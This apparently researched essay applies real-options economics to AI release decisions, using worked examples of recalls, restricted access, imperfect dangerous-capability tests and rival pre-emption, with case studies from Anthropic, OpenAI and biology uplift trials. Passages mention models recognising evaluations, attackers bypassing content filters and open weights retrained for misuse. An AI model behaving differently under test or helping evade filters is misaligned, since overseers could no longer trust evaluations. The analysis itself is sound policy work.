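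Anthropic was told to switch off a model at once, and bringing it back took 19 days. The company could have restored the service quickly on its own, but it needed the government's permission. A lab that expects a recall to be brief should therefore ask who will decide when it ends.

The episode also had some lasting effects. The new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Anthropic couldn't take back what users had learned in the three days before the order, but it had required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which would help it investigate misuse. It objected strongly to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow finding. The government could still recall the model, though, whereas no order could have brought back the weights if Anthropic had published them on 9 June.

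### The release that OpenAI could not take back

In July 2025, less than three months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI was about to publish a model's weights for the first time in years. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests and wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led research at the company, as also saying that the model "can't be deprecated".

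Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that OpenAI eventually released the model on 5 August, in two sizes. The smaller version is about 12.8 gigabytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so almost anyone can keep a copy. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm.

Before publishing, the company tested whether attackers could raise the larger model to the company's High threshold. It trained the model for misuse using its own advanced methods, and concluded that the model still fell short in both biology and cybersecurity. It also concluded that the release would not make open models significantly more capable in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model nearly matched the version trained for misuse.

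These are good questions for a lab to ask before an irreversible step, but the answers have limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. A lab can respond to each discovery if the model runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, its tests have to allow for discoveries that nobody has made yet. The comparison with existing models also gets easier to pass over time, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

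In April OpenAI launched an update that it could reverse, despite a vague doubt about it. When it wanted more evidence about a release in July that it couldn't reverse, it waited. This is roughly what the theory recommends, but reversibility may not fully explain the difference, because the July tests were about weapons and hacking, which would justify more caution about any kind of release.

### Putting a price on reversal

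Most of these cases are only partly reversible. Economists Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly analysed this kind of case in 1996, calling it costly reversibility. Their firm can sell a machine it no longer needs, but only for less than it paid. The purchase would be completely reversible if the firm could get the full price back, and irreversible if nobody would take the machine at all. The firm buys a machine when business is good enough, sells one when business is bad enough, and otherwise does nothing. The bigger the gap between the two prices, the better business has to be before the firm buys and the worse it has to get before the firm sells.

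*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies the idea to AI companies. In its model, a developer can choose between a cheap, easily reversed "patch" and a more expensive, harder-to-reverse "pivot", such as a new base model. The best plan is to wait, patch, wait again and occasionally pivot, which resembles the way labs release products. The model is a theory with predictions to test, and it is mainly about reputation and profit. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The episode suggests that a lab following this pattern may check a patch too lightly because it seems so easy to reverse.

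When a lab recalls a model, it has to deal with refunds, broken products and angry customers. There is also residual harm, which continues after the recall, for example through stolen weights or knowledge already passed on.

We can now go back to the example and let the lab recall its model. It releases the model through its own servers in period one, again expecting 2.5. It then learns the truth. If the model is harmless, the lab leaves it available and earns another 10. If the model is dangerous, the lab withdraws it and, for the moment, we assume that all the harm stops. The release is worth

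2.5 + 0.85 × 10 = 11

This is more than the 8.5 from waiting. The prospect of learning still adds 6 to the value of waiting, but it now also adds 6 to the value of releasing, which rises from 5, its value when the lab publishes the weights, to 11. The prospect of learning therefore no longer favours either choice. Mäler (2002) makes the same point in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* about any decision that a planner can completely reverse at no cost.

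A lab that eventually wants to publish its weights can do this too, by offering the model through its servers in period one and publishing the weights in period two if the model proves harmless. That plan is also worth 11, as long as the published model earns the same 10.

Now suppose that some of the second-period harm survives the recall. Call the surviving share s. Releasing now is worth

11 − 0.15 × 50 × s = 11 − 7.5s

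When s is one third, this comes to 8.5, the same as waiting. If more than a third of the harm survives, the lab should wait. If four fifths survives, the release is worth 5, the same as publishing the weights. A recall would then prevent 10 of harm but give up 10 of earnings, so the lab would gain nothing from it.

The same calculation gives the probability of danger below which the lab should release the model. With a perfect recall, this limit is 20%, the old limit for a now-or-never choice. If a third of the harm survives a recall, the limit is 15%. If four fifths survives, it is 11%, the limit for publishing weights. So even when a model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab has to estimate how much harm a recall would prevent before deciding how cautious to be.

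The answer probably varies with the type of misuse. A scammer who needs the model to write every message has to stop or find another model once it is no longer available. Someone who has used it to design a pathogen can keep the design. In cybersecurity, attackers keep the flaws they have found, but these become less useful as the systems' owners fix them. These examples don't give a precise share, but it seems the share could easily exceed a third for a pathogen design, and much less easily for mass-produced scams.

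The direct cost of a recall adds to the harm that remains after it. Releasing now is better than waiting as long as the two total less than about 17, which is a third of 50.

The lab might also fail to go through with the recall, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025. If the model is dangerous, a failed recall would mean a loss of 40 in period two instead of 0. If a successful recall stops all the harm, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of failure exceeds about 42%. A lab that has never withdrawn a popular model may find it hard to estimate whether its chance of failure is that high.

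The advice to start small when better information is coming doesn't always hold if a project can be undone at a cost. Mäler finds that if the cost of restoring land rises in proportion to the area restored, the prospect of learning can make the best first step either smaller or larger. It can be larger if, without any news, the planner would have paid to undo much of the project anyway, because news can show that some of the undoing is unnecessary. Mäler suggests that such results may explain why serious scholars disagree about whether future knowledge is a reason to cut greenhouse gases faster today.

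### Starting with a few users

The lab can also begin with restricted access. Suppose that vetted partners get 4 of benefit from the model in each period, compared with 10 for the public, and that a dangerous model does only 5 of harm in their hands, compared with 50. After period one the lab widens access if the model has proved safe and ends it if not. This is worth

(4 − 0.15 × 5) + 0.85 × 10 = 11.75

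It is the best option so far, though it beats the 11 from a broad release with a perfect recall by only 0.75. The two plans are identical in period two, so the choice between them depends on period one. For a probability of danger p, restricted access is better when

4 − 5p > 10 − 50p

which means when p is above about 13%. The lab's estimate of 15% is just over the line. If the lab were a little more confident in the model, it should release broadly and rely on the recall.

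Residual harm makes the case for restricted access much stronger. If a third of the second-period harm survives a recall under both plans, the value of broad release falls to 8.5, but the value of restricted access falls only to 11.5. The threshold between the two plans drops from 13% to 10%. Even if all the harm from restricted access continued into the second period, that plan would still be worth 11, because it does so little harm to begin with. A lab that doubts its ability to recall a model can offset much of that risk by limiting who gets it first.

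This depends on the assumption that vetting users carefully prevents nine tenths of the harm. A criminal might still take over a partner's account, or one of the partner's employees might misuse the model. If the harm under restricted access were more than 10 per period instead of 5, a broad release with a perfect recall would be better. If it were more than about 27, the lab should give nobody access until it knows more.

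## When is another test worth the delay?

In the example so far, the lab learns the whole truth about its model by waiting one period. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so a lab with one unclear result needs to know how accurate the next test must be to justify holding the model back.

Decision theorists value a test by its effect on the decision. The value of information is the expected value of the lab's best plan with the test, minus the expected value of its best plan without it. This is the 3.5 we worked out earlier for a test that settles the question before period two, and zero for a test that can't change the decision.

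### A test that makes mistakes

Suppose the lab can run a test that flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of harmless ones (its specificity). The result will arrive just before period two, and the lab still can't recall the weights once it has published them.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. At a 15% probability of danger, 150 of them are dangerous, and the test flags 135 of those and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 170 of the 850 harmless models. That makes 305 flagged models, of which 135 are dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

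P(dangerous | flag) = (0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 44%

A clear result lowers the probability to about 2%, because only 15 of the 695 cleared models are dangerous.

Most flagged models are harmless, but the lab should still hold back any model that the test flags, because 44% is well above the 20% limit for releasing. If it releases only after a clear result, waiting is worth

0.85 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.15 × 0.1 × 40 = 6.2

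The first part is the lab's benefit from harmless models that pass. The second is the net loss from dangerous models that also pass, each of which causes 50 units of harm and brings 10 units of benefit. Publishing now is worth 5, and testing first is worth 1.2 more, so the lab should wait.

If the specificity is only 60%, the test still catches nine in ten dangerous models, but waiting for it is worth only 4.5, and the lab should publish now. The extra false alarms reverse the decision because the model is probably harmless, so most of the loss that waiting can cause comes from holding back a harmless model and losing its benefit. With a sensitivity of 90%, the specificity has to be at least about 66% to justify the delay.

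| Sensitivity | Specificity | Danger after a flag | Danger after a clear result | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 8.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 44% | 2% | 6.2 |
| 90% | 60% | 28% | 3% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 10% | 16% | 2% | 2.5 |

The test in the bottom row resembles the easy quizzes that nearly every new model passes, where a pass counts as a flag. The lab would release the model after either result, so waiting is worth 2.5, the same as waiting with no test.

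Whether a test is worth the delay depends partly on how likely the lab thinks danger is before running it. If the test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a lab that starts with a probability of danger below about 14% should publish now. The test is most useful, with a value of 5.6, to a lab that starts at 20% and would otherwise be indifferent between publishing now and never publishing.

A faster test can be worth more than a more accurate one. Suppose that benefits and harms build up evenly over time, and that the weaker test, with 60% specificity, takes only a quarter of a period. The lab can then offer a cleared model for 1.75 periods, so waiting for this test is worth 1.75 × 4.5, or about 7.9. Waiting for the better test, which takes a full period, is worth only 6.2.

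### How informative real trials have been

Labs don't know the sensitivity or specificity of their dangerous-capability tests, because nobody has a large set of models known to be dangerous. For biology, the best evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on safe tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.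 Anthropic has not named the wet-lab trial it supported, but it was probably this one, since one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent both with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

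There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% of people kept human cells alive and growing, against 55% in the other group, and the AI group got there about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

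The low completion rates left the trial with little power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Power is a kind of sensitivity, so we can put these figures into the example. Suppose we call a model dangerous if it doubles a novice's odds, and a harmless model sets off a false alarm 5% of the time. Waiting for the trial is worth 4.2, and the lab should publish now. A result like the real one would lower the probability of danger only from 15% to 11%. If we instead call a model dangerous only when it triples the odds, waiting is worth 6.5 and the lab should hold the model back. So the lab has to decide how large an effect would worry it before it can decide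 whether to wait for a trial. These calculations ignore the partial results, which also carry some information.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested that AI helps. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. But with four successes among ten people, even if AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time.

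The effects are larger and clearer when novices work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure for non-experts who wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

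A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), takes results like these to mean that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That reading is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one underpowered laboratory trial, and there is some evidence against it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. AISI says it aims to publish more of this work, but until it does, outsiders can't easily compare it with the Massachusetts trial.

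Planning an attack on paper is another common proxy task. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Zhang and colleagues write that the trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

Amazon ran a much bigger study, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected plans involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 527 non-experts. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear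 both when people wrote a plan with the model from scratch and when they used it to revise an existing plan. The 139 participants in the biology part showed no material improvement, even though experts judged the model's instructions to be of expert quality in 19% of the AI-assisted plans.

In the radiological part, the model did exceed the threshold. Amazon retrained it, updated its content filters and retested it. The new version stayed below the threshold. In our example, a flag costs the lab everything the model would have earned. A lab that can fix the problem and retest loses much less to a false alarm, so waiting for a test can be worthwhile even if the test is less specific.

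### When the results come late

The dates support Anthropic's complaint that wet-lab studies finish too late for the newest models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial on 22 August 2025 and published the results almost six months later. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped with the trial, counted four new frontier models during the trial alone. It also says companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

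Test results from an older model are mostly useful when they are alarming. If novices succeed with last year's model, they will probably succeed with a better one too. A reassuring result doesn't carry over, because the new model may be able to do what the old one couldn't. A lab that is holding a model back therefore can't rely on an old result, since it needs a reassuring one before it can release the model.

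METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, in addition to quick tests of every new model. The trials would show how far to trust the quick tests. If a trial revealed a problem, the company could tighten the safeguards on models it had already released. METR stresses that this works only if the release is meaningfully reversible, which publishing weights is not, and if a few months of higher risk are tolerable.

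The industry also has some control over the delay. The Massachusetts trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. METR found skilled staff harder to find than money, and four people had worked on the trial for more than a year. But once a team has recruited its participants, adding another model is straightforward. If developers paid for a permanent trial that kept recruiting, researchers could add a new model within days instead of having to design a study first.

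Forecasts give a rough idea of what such a trial is worth. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the Massachusetts results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, five times the true figure. The participants also estimated the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. After they saw the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change theirs. Their median estimate was 0.7% for the case where a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without.

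A lab can ask its own staff the same kind of question before it commits to a trial. Suppose its estimate of danger would fall from 15% to 10% after a good result and more than double after a bad one. The two results would then lead to different decisions, and the trial may be worth the delay.

### Where tests go wrong

A fault in a test can lower its specificity, making a harmless model look dangerous, or its sensitivity, making a dangerous model look harmless.

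Benchmarks that have become too easy are the most obvious cause of low specificity, and METR observes that models tend to beat new biology benchmarks within months. Contamination has a similar effect, because a model trained on the questions and answers may get them right from memory without being able to handle a new problem.

In a trial with people, however, leaked answers can hide a real effect. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found benchmark questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early. Anyone in the internet-only group who copies such an answer makes the AI group's advantage look smaller. The same study had a milder version of this problem on a long virology task, where the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper and AI then made no clear difference.

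Weak elicitation, or failing to get the best out of a model, also lowers sensitivity. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, scoring 0.49 against 0.25 on one molecular biology test. In the Massachusetts trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Better training might have helped them, although Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Sensitivity could fall further if models recognise the tests, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

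Even a well-run test shows only what a model can do with the tools available at the time. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best software that outside developers had built around models raised the average success rate on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. The trials also focus on novices. METR points out that it would be much harder to test whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapon designs, and argues that researchers should start piloting such studies now.

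### Learning by waiting and learning by use

A lab can learn some things before it releases a model. It can run harder benchmarks, as OpenAI did in its follow-up tests on Astra, or wait for a trial to end. It can learn other things only once people use the model: how often they try to misuse it, which tricks get past the lab's filters, and how many honest customers the filters block.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 before finishing its tests, it expected to learn from both further testing and the model's use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed it. Meanwhile, the company planned to monitor traffic for attacks that got past its filters. It would use what it saw, along with expert advice, to judge such things as how many people might attempt an attack and how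 long they would need the model.

Information that comes only from use changes the comparison between a full stop and a small release. Suppose that the lab can get the test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity only by watching people use the model. If it stops completely, it learns nothing, and waiting is worth 2.5. If it gives access to vetted partners, who get 4 of benefit and would do 5 of harm with a dangerous model, the plan is worth

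(4 − 0.15 × 5) + 6.2 = 9.45

That is far better than a full stop, and better than the 5 from publishing the weights. Much of the difference comes from the information. Even if the partners got no benefit from the model, their access would still be worth 5.45, because the lab would accept an expected harm of 0.75 in return for a much better decision in period two.

If the lab would learn the same things during a full stop, the stop is worth 6.2 and the small release is ahead by only 3.25, the partners' net gain. The limit on harm from the small release is then 27 per period, as we found earlier. If the lab can learn only from use, the limit rises to about 51. So before a lab stops completely, it should ask what it expects to learn during the pause.

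Suppose a broad release would settle the question completely, while the small one would give only imperfect evidence. If a recall would undo all the harm, the broad release is worth 11, compared with 9.45 for the small one. But if more than about 23% of the harm would remain after a recall, the small release is better, because it would do much less harm if the model turned out to be dangerous.

The lab also has to be able to see what users are doing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company again keeps users' data for 30 days by default with this model, which only vetted organisations can use. Publishing a model's weights would let far more people use it, but the developer would see very little of what they did with it.

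A lab chooses the users in a small release for being trustworthy, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many criminals would want the model. There are also too few users to catch rare events. If none of 1,000 users misuses the model, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be 300,000 people among 100 million users. A month without incidents among vetted partners is better evidence about what the model can do with good tools and whether the filters get in the way of real work.

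Some information that seems to require a release is available without one. Before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic placed the new filters on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and paid outsiders to try to break them. The lab learned how real attackers might approach its defences without releasing the model it was worried about.

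## When does waiting cost more than it saves?

So far, a lab that waits has lost only one period of earnings. In practice, waiting can have worse consequences. If criminals break into a hospital's computers in March, a defensive tool that the lab releases in June comes too late to help. A competitor might also publish a similar model while the lab waits, and the lab would then lose earnings without preventing the harm.

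### When caution is hard to undo

Climate economists have long argued about when to cut emissions, because acting and waiting both have irreversible costs. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before all the evidence is in. But a country that replaces its coal plants early can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild, so there is also a reason to wait. Charles Kolstad studied the two effects together in 1996, and Robert Pindyck did so later in his work on the timing of environmental policy. Because the effects favor opposite choices, a government can't tell whether to act early or wait just from knowing that better information is coming.

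Ulph and Ulph (1997) questioned whether a government that expects to learn more should cut emissions faster now. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the known conditions for concluding that it should, or that it should cut them more slowly. In an empirical model, they found that most parameter values favoured smaller cuts now.

The conditions they tested come from Larry Epstein, who worked out in 1980 when better information favours flexibility. They concern how much a decision maker would later value having kept a little more flexibility today, which depends on what the decision maker believes by then. If that value is higher on average for someone who has become surer, in either direction, than for someone still undecided, better information is a reason to keep more flexibility; if it is lower on average, better information is a reason to keep less.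 When neither pattern holds for all beliefs, the theorem is inconclusive.

The lab's choice about publishing weights fits the first pattern. If the lab still sees a 15% chance of danger in period two, it would publish the weights anyway, so it gains nothing from having withheld them. If it knows the truth by then, having withheld them is worth 6 on average, as we calculated earlier. The prospect of learning therefore favours waiting.

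Now suppose the lab can completely withdraw a released model but can never make up for a missed launch, perhaps because its customers will have built their products on something else. Holding back is then worth 0 whatever the lab learns. Releasing is worth 5 if the lab learns nothing and 11 if it learns the truth, so the same difference of 6 now counts in favour of releasing.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give a general rule that covers both cases. They calculate what future information would be worth after each possible first step, and the prospect of learning favours the step after which it is worth more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* similarly finds that learning favours caution if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, and suggests that this is more common than economists had recognised.

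Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish technical from economic irreversibility. A town that allows a steel mill beside a lake could later have the owner convert the mill into a bowling alley, but this matters only if the town thinks the conversion might one day be worth the cost. Similarly, a lab can nearly always restart a paused training run from a saved copy. But if it expects the half-trained model to be obsolete by the time it could resume, it will never want to restart, so pausing the run has the same effect as cancelling it.

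Harm can also take time to become irreversible. Criminals might need months to learn to make full use of a model that runs on a lab's servers, and the lab could withdraw it before then. Fisher and Hanemann find that with this kind of lag, the prospect of learning may strengthen or weaken the case for acting immediately. They expect that it usually strengthens the case, but call this an intuition that researchers must check in each instance.

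### What people lose during a delay

Waiting is worth 3.5 more than publishing in our example, so publishing becomes the better choice only if the delay causes more than 3.5 of additional permanent loss. Suppose defenders would have used the model in period one to prevent 4 of damage from cyberattacks, on top of the benefits we have already counted. Publishing would then be worth 9, compared with 8.5 for waiting. Publishing is also better if the delay permanently destroys more than about 41% of the later benefits.

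This argument supports a small release better than a broad one. If the lab publishes the weights, attackers get the model on the same day as defenders. If it gives access only to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, those defenders can start fixing flaws while the lab continues its tests. Limited access mainly hurts defenders who are too small or too obscure for the lab to vet, such as a volunteer who maintains widely used free software.

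Caution does much more harm when it lasts. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) give the example of nuclear power, which they think regulation kept too expensive. They estimate that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. Repealing a rule can't undo those deaths. They also argue that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, so a delay could lead to deaths on the same scale as the risks that motivate it.

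Both points are reasonable, but the nuclear example is about decades of restrictions. Unlike a lab that waits a few weeks for a particular test, a lab that waits with no idea of what would change its mind risks losing the benefits for years without ever reaching a better decision.

### If a rival publishes first

The option to wait is worth less if a competitor can take it away by acting first, which economists call pre-emption. A company with the sole right to build a hotel on a beach can wait for better tourism forecasts without losing the site. If anyone can build there, a competitor may build first while the company waits.

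Suppose a rival may publish the weights of an equivalent model at the start of period one. If it does, and the danger is real, the rival's model causes harm of 50 in each period, and a second model from our lab adds nothing to this. If our lab waits, it loses half its customers to the rival and earns 5 in period two instead of 10. If our lab publishes at once, it keeps all its earnings.

| | Rival holds back | Rival publishes |
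|---|---|---|
| Lab publishes now | 5 | 5 |
| Lab waits | 8.5 | −10 |

The −10 consists of 5 in late earnings minus 0.15 × 100 = 15 in expected harm. The lab releases its own model in period two whatever it has learned, because this no longer makes any difference to the harm. If q is the probability that the rival publishes, the lab should wait when

(1 − q) × 3.5 > q × 15

which means when q is below about 19%. Above that, publishing now is better, even though nothing about the model or the tests has changed. If the lab has five such rivals, and each decides independently, a chance of just over 4% for each of them is enough.

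The 19% limit is sensitive to the assumptions, and most of the plausible changes raise it.

| Change to the example | Publish now if the rival's chance is above |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| A second dangerous model adds half as much harm again | 30% |
| The rival publishes at the start of period two instead | 32% |
| The lab gives vetted partners access while it waits | 38% |
| A second dangerous model doubles the harm | 82% |
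| The lab counts benefits to the rival's customers too | Never |

The last row matters most. When the rival publishes, the expected harm is 15 whatever our lab does. Publishing first only increases our lab's own earnings, from 5 to 20. The public benefits about equally from either company's model. Someone who cared equally about everybody would therefore want our lab to wait, since waiting does some good if the rival holds back and no harm if it doesn't.

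A lab that wants to be first for the world's sake also needs to argue that its model would do less harm than the rival's. This is hard to defend if the lab publishes the weights, and easier if it keeps the model on its own servers.

The lab's choice can also affect how fast its rivals progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown by US companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to distil (that is, to train new models on their outputs) and weaker models and methods to steal. If they are right, a leading lab that assumes its rivals' progress is fixed will overestimate its chance of being overtaken.

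### When every lab reasons this way

The rival faces the same choice as our lab. Each would prefer to wait if it knew that the other would too, because 8.5 is more than 5. But each will wait only if it is at least 81% sure that the other will. If both are only 80% sure, both publish before anyone knows whether the models are safe, because each fears that the other will. There is then a 15% chance that two dangerous models are public and can't be recalled.

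The problem is worse if the labs must share the market. Suppose two labs that release at the same time each get half the usual earnings. If both wait, each expects 0.85 × 5 = 4.25. A lab that releases early while the other waits gets 5, so each should release early even if it is certain the other will wait. When both do, each gets −5, which is worse than if neither had ever released a model. In this version, trusting the other lab to wait isn't enough, and something has to make early release less attractive.

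AI companies are aware of this problem. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field and show that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies copy them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this works better when the company is ahead, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the strategy makes other companies compete on capability as well as safety. That is a bad trade if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes they are.

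The companies' safety frameworks also address competition. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

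Anthropic's policy had a similar clause for about 16 months from October 2024, but it also covered a rival that was about to cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements because it would add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it dropped its wider pledge to pause on its own, and its promise to delay development now depends largely on whether it has a significant lead.

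OpenAI's clause is safer in one respect, because it applies only after the rival has released something. A lab in our example can therefore follow such a rule and still wait. A clause that a forecast can trigger is much closer to the reasoning behind the 19% limit. Two labs with forecast-based clauses could each lower their safeguards because they expected the other to do so. Both kinds of clause also assume that a second risky model adds little harm, and the table shows how much depends on that assumption.

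### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, before the company trains it to be useful and safe. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment before training its next generation of models, and needed time to improve how it protects the weights and shapes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

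Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. But one day's share price is weak evidence about the cost of waiting, because investors may have welcomed the extra caution or thought six weeks was too short to matter.

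The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI takeoff to estimate how much the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The model simulates how quickly AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the delay stops one training run while the rest of the company's research continues. Researchers can keep experimenting with existing models and apply their discoveries to the January run.

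The same group's estimates for other measures suggest that restricting research has a larger effect. Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on such research.

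| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | AI's rapid acceleration of its own progress comes about a year later |

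These figures measure different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. They also assume that companies keep the waiting periods throughout the takeoff, whereas Anthropic has adopted its 14-day wait only as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's latest model themselves and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

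All these estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research works. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI is slower to develop good judgement about research whose value is hard to measure. This change moves the predicted automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. Both versions assume that computing power grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year, however fast AI progresses. The 2 to 3 days suggest that the delay has a small effect on timing, but they are not a precise forecast.

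The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and leaves out how well Anthropic will protect the model that has them, which is the purpose of the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from its frontier teams to alignment and other projects. If they make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The company will have given up six weeks of its lead for only a few extra days if they achieve little.

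Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is happening. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company was taking several costly steps, and defended its refusal to stop altogether. This commenter argued that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds it and 60% when anyone else does, the careful company shouldn't drop out. The argument depends on those two estimates, and a company has an obvious interest in believing that AI is more likely to go well if it does the building.

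A lab may also have better ways to improve safety than slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a lab that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Slower capabilities research gives the lab more time to learn about safety before each new ability arrives, but it also exposes society to the risks of each capability level for longer. In Gan's baseline, rapid development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The lab can cut this to 51% by moving computing power from customers to safety research early on. The best plan Gan tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

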